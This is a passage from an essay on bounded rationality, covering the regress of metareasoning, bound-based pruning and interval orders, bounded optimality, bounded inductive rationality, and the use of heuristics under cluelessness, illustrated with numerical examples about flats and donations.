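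These higher levels of reasoning can easily take more computation than they are worth. Suppose half of a planner's problems are like the first example, where computing gains $3, and in the other half it gains nothing. Each computation costs $1. A planner that always computes gains 50 cents per problem on average. One that computed only when it helped would gain $1, minus the cost of identifying those problems. If identifying them costs more than 50 cents per problem, the planner should compute every time. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) warns that even perfect reasoning about one's own reasoning can do worse than none, because it may reach the same solution after more computation.

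Thorstad discusses several ways to stop the regress. Barton Lipman's approach is to show that the series of problems converges to a limit, and to have the agent do what is best at that limit. But the limit may lie beyond infinitely many levels, and it is hard to believe that a person choosing a pension faces such a problem. Philippe Mongin looked for an action that rational deliberation would lead to at every high enough level. He found one only when the agent's method returns the same action whatever the facts are, and such a method is usually bad. Jon Elster proposed that the agent stop at some level and do something satisfactory. Thorstad replies that the agent must still set how good an option must be to count as satisfactory and the order in which to search, and can deliberate about those too.

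On Thorstad's own view, a person faces only the levels at which she can do something, and each level has its own correct answer. At most of the higher levels, that answer is to do nothing. This explains how a choice can be rational without an infinite series of earlier choices, but not how the saver can find that choice. In practice, she has to start with some rule whose value she hasn't calculated.

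### Discarding options by their bounds

A planner can sometimes tell, without estimating any probabilities, that more thought isn't worthwhile. Suppose a tenant is comparing four flats. She has only partly worked out their values, but she can put bounds on each.

| Flat | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 90 |
| 2 | 60 | 75 |
| 3 | 50 | 65 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 |

She can discard flat 3, because it is worth at most 65 and flat 1 is worth at least 70. If her bounds are correct, she will never discard the best flat, since no other flat's lower bound can exceed the best flat's true value.

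After another hour, she finds that flat 1 is worth between 77 and 85. She discards flat 2, which leaves flats 1 and 4. Flat 1 is worth at least 77 and flat 4 at most 80, so a single subtraction shows that she loses at most 3 points if she takes flat 1 now. She should stop if the effort of comparing the two accurately would outweigh those 3 points.

*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) describes a planner that uses past changes in its bounds to predict, at each point on its route, what another round of computation would achieve. If it has no past changes to use, it runs another round. The time needed for the prediction grows only in proportion to the number of available actions, so the planner can repeat it along the route.

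The tenant's bounds also give her an order over her options. Let x ≻ y if x's lower bound is above y's upper bound. This relation is transitive because if x ≻ y and y ≻ z, then x's lower bound is above y's upper bound, which is at least as high as y's lower bound, which is above z's upper bound. Mathematicians call this an interval order.

Luce's semiorders, in which an agent misses differences below a fixed threshold, are interval orders whose intervals all have the same length. When the lengths vary, his second condition can fail. Suppose the tenant knows only that three flats are worth 90 to 95, 70 to 75 and 50 to 55, and that a fourth is worth 40 to 100. She can rank the first three but can't rank the fourth against any of them. With a fixed threshold, this couldn't happen, because the fourth would have to differ noticeably from the first or the third.

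She has no preference between any of the remaining flats, because she would have discarded any flat that was certainly worse than another. These overlaps are like the rounding agent's ties in that PI-transitivity fails if she treats them as indifference, but not if she treats them as gaps in her preferences. Either way, a rent cut that adds one point to flat 4 won't make her prefer it to flat 1.

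As she calculates further, her correct bounds can only narrow. She keeps every strict preference she has and fills some of the gaps in her ranking. The flats' exact values determine the right complete ranking, so unlike the woman with open weights, she can close her gaps by calculating for longer.

### Judging the program instead of the choice

The regress arises when an agent tries to find the best way to think about each decision. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by judging the whole program that produces an agent's decisions. They begin with a perfectly rational agent, which always takes the action with the highest expected utility. No real chess computer can do this under tournament rules, because its clock runs while it computes. A program that would eventually find the perfect move doesn't help if it takes 10⁵⁰ times too long.

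They call an agent bounded-optimal if its program does at least as well, on average, as any other program its machine could run. If M is the machine, E the set of environments the agent may face and V the expected utility of running program l there, the best program is

l* = the program l that maximises V(l, M, E), among all programs that M can run.

By definition, the machine can run this program. V also accounts for thinking time, because a slow program may act too late.

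Their simplest agents run a fixed sequence of decision procedures. At the deadline, the agent follows the recommendation of the best procedure it has finished. In an example adapted from theirs, three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and lead to choices worth 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 on average. The deadline is equally likely to come at any time in the next 10 seconds, and an agent that has finished nothing gets zero.

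| Program | Expected value |
|---|---|
| 2-second procedure | 0.24 |
| 5-second procedure | 0.25 |
| 7-second procedure | 0.21 |
| 2-second, then 5-second | 0.30 |
| 2-second, then 7-second | 0.28 |

The best program runs the quickest procedure first and then the 5-second one. It has a 50% chance of using only the first result and a 30% chance of using the second, so its value is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.30. If the agent knew the deadline in advance, it would need to run only the best procedure it could finish in time.

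Russell and Subramanian tested the idea in a simulated mail sorter that has to read each address before the next letter arrives. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence of procedures did about 7% better than the best single procedure on the same hardware.

### Must the best program choose transitively?

An optimal program's choices can form a cycle. Suppose a tenant uses the best program in the table. The 2-second procedure compares flats by commuting time and the 5-second one compares them by total value. Flat X has the highest total value, followed by Y and then Z, but Z has a shorter commute than X. She gets these choices:

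1. X or Y, with 8 seconds to decide. She finishes both procedures and takes X.
2. Y or Z, with 8 seconds. She takes Y.
3. X or Z, with 3 seconds. She finishes only the first procedure and takes Z.

Her choices form a cycle, although no other program in the table does better on average. In Russell and Subramanian's model, the agent starts afresh after each choice, so it can't use the first two choices to make the third. A machine with more memory could, but whether it should depends on how often this would help and the computing resources it would need. Even with a fixed amount of time, the best available procedure may be intransitive, since, as we saw, a rule that ignores small differences can lose less value than one that sorts options into bands.

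Bounded optimality requires a complete and transitive ranking of programs, because V gives each program a number. That number comes from a utility function that Russell and Subramanian treat as external to the agent, such as a designer's. If the designer knows that exploiters will take advantage of cycles, a program that produces cycles will get a lower V. If exploiters are rare, a program that occasionally loses to them may still be the best. And if the designer has open weights, like the woman, different programs may be best at different weights, with none best overall.

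Someone also has to find the best program. A machine with eight megabytes of memory can hold 2 to the power of 2²⁶ programs, far too many to try. Russell and Subramanian therefore suggest a weaker standard, under which a program only has to match its rivals when running on a machine faster by some constant factor. They build one such program by running procedures designed for deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, and so on. In their example, this program on a machine four times as fast is at least as good at every moment as the best program designed for the actual pattern of deadlines. This is useful for an agent that doesn't know how long it will have.

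### Learning which rules to follow

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, object that bounded optimality moves the hard problem from the agent to its designer. They propose a standard for agents that learn over a long series of decisions. An agent can meet this standard even if it starts with bad rules, as long as it keeps testing others and eventually follows the ones that perform as well as they predict.

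At each step t, the agent chooses an option, estimates the reward it will get (eₜ) and receives the actual reward (rₜ). Both numbers lie between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is a rule that specifies an option to choose and the reward to expect from it. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions.

- It doesn't overestimate its rewards in the long run, so the average of eₜ − rₜ ends up at or below zero.
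- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent keeps testing it by following its recommendations. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if its rewards in these tests fall further and further short of its promises in total.

An agent could face repeated bets on remote digits of π, like the one Savage imagined. In each round, it chooses between a payment equal to a binary digit, which is 0 or 1, and a certain payment of 0.6. Oesterheld and colleagues think the agent should take the 0.6, assuming that it can't predict the digits better than chance. Their two conditions explain why it will learn to do so. The estimate in the hypothesis "take the sure payment and expect 0.6" is always correct, so the agent can't go on rejecting the hypothesis, and from some point its own estimates must be at least 0.6. Since it mustn't overestimate, it must also earn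 at least 0.6 on average. Betting on the digits earns only 0.5 on average, so the agent must take the sure payment in almost every round.

The same reasoning applies to small improvements. If the sure payment were 0.501, the agent would eventually have to take it almost every time, although it might ignore the extra 0.001 for a very long time first.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that if the agent can efficiently identify an option that guarantees a certain reward, it will earn at least that much on average in the limit. They interpret this as immunity to money pumps and similar schemes. They also prove that if the agent chooses between lotteries whose expected rewards it can efficiently compute, it will converge on the lottery with the highest expected reward.

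These results allow some losses. An agent that lost $1 in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on would lose $1,000 in the first million rounds and keep losing after that, but its average loss per round would still shrink to zero. The conditions also don't guarantee that the agent's choices are transitive at any particular time. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified version of their theory could guarantee coherent estimates.

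They also show that the agent needs slightly more computing power than the hypotheses it considers. If it had only the same amount, some hypothesis would predict the agent's choice, recommend a different option and forecast the highest possible reward for that option, and the agent would never test that hypothesis.

Under this theory, a bounded agent can end up making the choices that maximize expected utility without calculating it each time. But this requires many decisions and a reward that the agent can observe as a number, and the woman choosing between law and music has neither.

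### Heuristics as good ways to decide

Some decisions give an agent nothing to learn from. *Heuristics for clueless agents* (Thorstad and Mogensen, 2020) considers the view that most of the expected value of our options lies in their effects on the distant future. We can rarely predict these effects, so it is unclear how someone who accepts this view could rationally decide even what time to get up. Thorstad and Mogensen reply that we often know how to decide without knowing which option is better.

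They illustrate this with three decisions. Someone with a billion dollars to give away should build detailed models of what different projects would achieve, including their long-term effects. Someone with $500 should let a larger organisation decide, or use a simple model. Someone deciding whether to get out of bed should choose quickly, without gathering evidence, and consider only the short term.

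They also argue that the rationality of a procedure differs from that of the choice it produces. For example, an investor makes a good choice by a bad procedure if he buys the shares with the highest expected utility only because mysterious voices told him to. A procedure also isn't rational just because it would be rational to adopt it. If an armed robber threatens to kill your children unless you open the safe, it may be rational to make yourself temporarily mad so that threats can't influence you, but what you then do will still be irrational.

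Heuristics can be good procedures because they save effort. They can also be more accurate than complex methods, because of the way prediction errors add up:

expected error = irreducible error + bias² + variance.

Bias is a method's tendency to give answers that are too high or too low. Variance is its tendency to give different answers when fitted to different data. Suppose a simple method of predicting how much a tenant will like a flat has a bias of 3 and a variance of 4, and a complex one has a bias of 1 and a variance of 16. Apart from the irreducible error, the simple method has a mean squared error of 3² + 4 = 13 and the complex one 1² + 16 = 17, so the simple method would be better even if neither took any computation.

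This argument is stronger for flats than for the distant future. The tenant can test both methods against flats she has lived in, but as Thorstad and Mogensen note, nobody has observed the long-term effects of getting up early. A rule that ignores those effects may give stable answers, but if most of the value lies in the long term, we can't tell how biased the rule is. The saving in effort is therefore the better defence of a quick choice, though it gives the person a good reason only to stop thinking, not to believe she has chosen the better option. Thorstad and Mogensen concede much of this, since they claim only that how such people should make up their minds is clearer than how they should act.

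They may also have moved part of the problem from choosing actions to choosing decision procedures. They reject the advice to gather more evidence partly because we are as clueless about the effects of gathering it as about the effects of most other actions. But deciding quickly has long-term effects too. By Thorstad's later standard, a decision procedure is rational only when no alternative has a higher expected utility. If that standard is right, identifying the best procedure may be as hard as identifying the best action.

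### Must a heuristic track expected value?

DiGiovanni, who defended preferential gaps against Grilo, sets a stricter standard for heuristics when people justify a preference by an option's total consequences for everyone. He thinks we then need a reason to believe that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give the option favoured by the heuristic a higher expected value. We don't have to calculate that value ourselves. But if our understanding of the consequences is too coarse to support such a belief, he considers the options incomparable.

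Sempere objects to judging decisions by what an idealised self would conclude. His idealised self might predict a coin toss by simulating it in detail, but Sempere can still say that heads has a 50% chance. He is right about the coin, but DiGiovanni could agree. If you think your idealised self is equally likely to be sure of heads or sure of tails, your best estimate of its probability for heads is 50%.

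Sempere also argues that we can compare options without computing expected values. For example, he can believe that a very muscular man would lift more than him without knowing how much either could lift. In another example, an action has an unknown probability p of making things better by an amount P, and an unknown probability q of making them worse by Q. If he has reason to think that p is larger than q and P is larger than Q, he prefers to take the action.

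We can test all three views on the donor with $500. Suppose no larger organisation will decide for her, and she can give the money to a food bank or a pandemic prevention project. She spends an evening on a simple model, and it favours the project.

Thorstad and Mogensen would say that she decided reasonably. A month of research might improve her choice, but it would take far more than $500 worth of effort.

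Sempere's answer depends on what the planner believes about the project's possible gains and losses compared with the food bank. Suppose she thinks the project has a 10% to 20% chance of doing better by 5 to 10 units, and a 2% to 5% chance of doing worse by 1 to 4 units. Her least favourable estimates give it an expected advantage of 0.10 × 5 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.3 units, so the project is better on every estimate she considers reasonable, although she has no single expected value for it. Sempere is right that the planner can prefer the project. But the case also meets DiGiovanni's condition, because she has a reason to expect that a more exact calculation would favour the project.

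Now suppose she can't rule out that the project would backfire, with a loss of up to 40 units. Its expected advantage could then be as low as 0.10 × 5 − 0.05 × 40 = −1.5 units, so the comparison could go either way. The project still comes out ahead in the model she made in an evening, but only because the model leaves out this possibility. DiGiovanni would say that she has no justified preference on altruistic grounds, and that most real choices are like this once we count all their effects.

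Sempere argues that a planner's current estimate of a project's value should already account for its unknown effects. If she expects to learn something that will make the project look worse, she should lower her estimate now. This rule is sound for a planner who has a single estimate, but it doesn't show that she must have one. If she has a range of estimates, she can apply the rule to each of them, and the range will be as wide as before. DiGiovanni adds that not knowing whether the unknown effects are good or bad overall is no reason to treat them as exactly balanced. Thorstad and Mogensen agree that such a balance would usually be a striking coincidence.

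The donor could form a preference if she had better bounds. If she learned that the project could do no more than 9 units of harm, its expected advantage would be at least 0.10 × 5 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.05 units, and she could prefer it without resolving any other question. The research needed to establish this bound would probably cost more than a $500 donation, but it could easily be worth paying for if she were donating a billion dollars.
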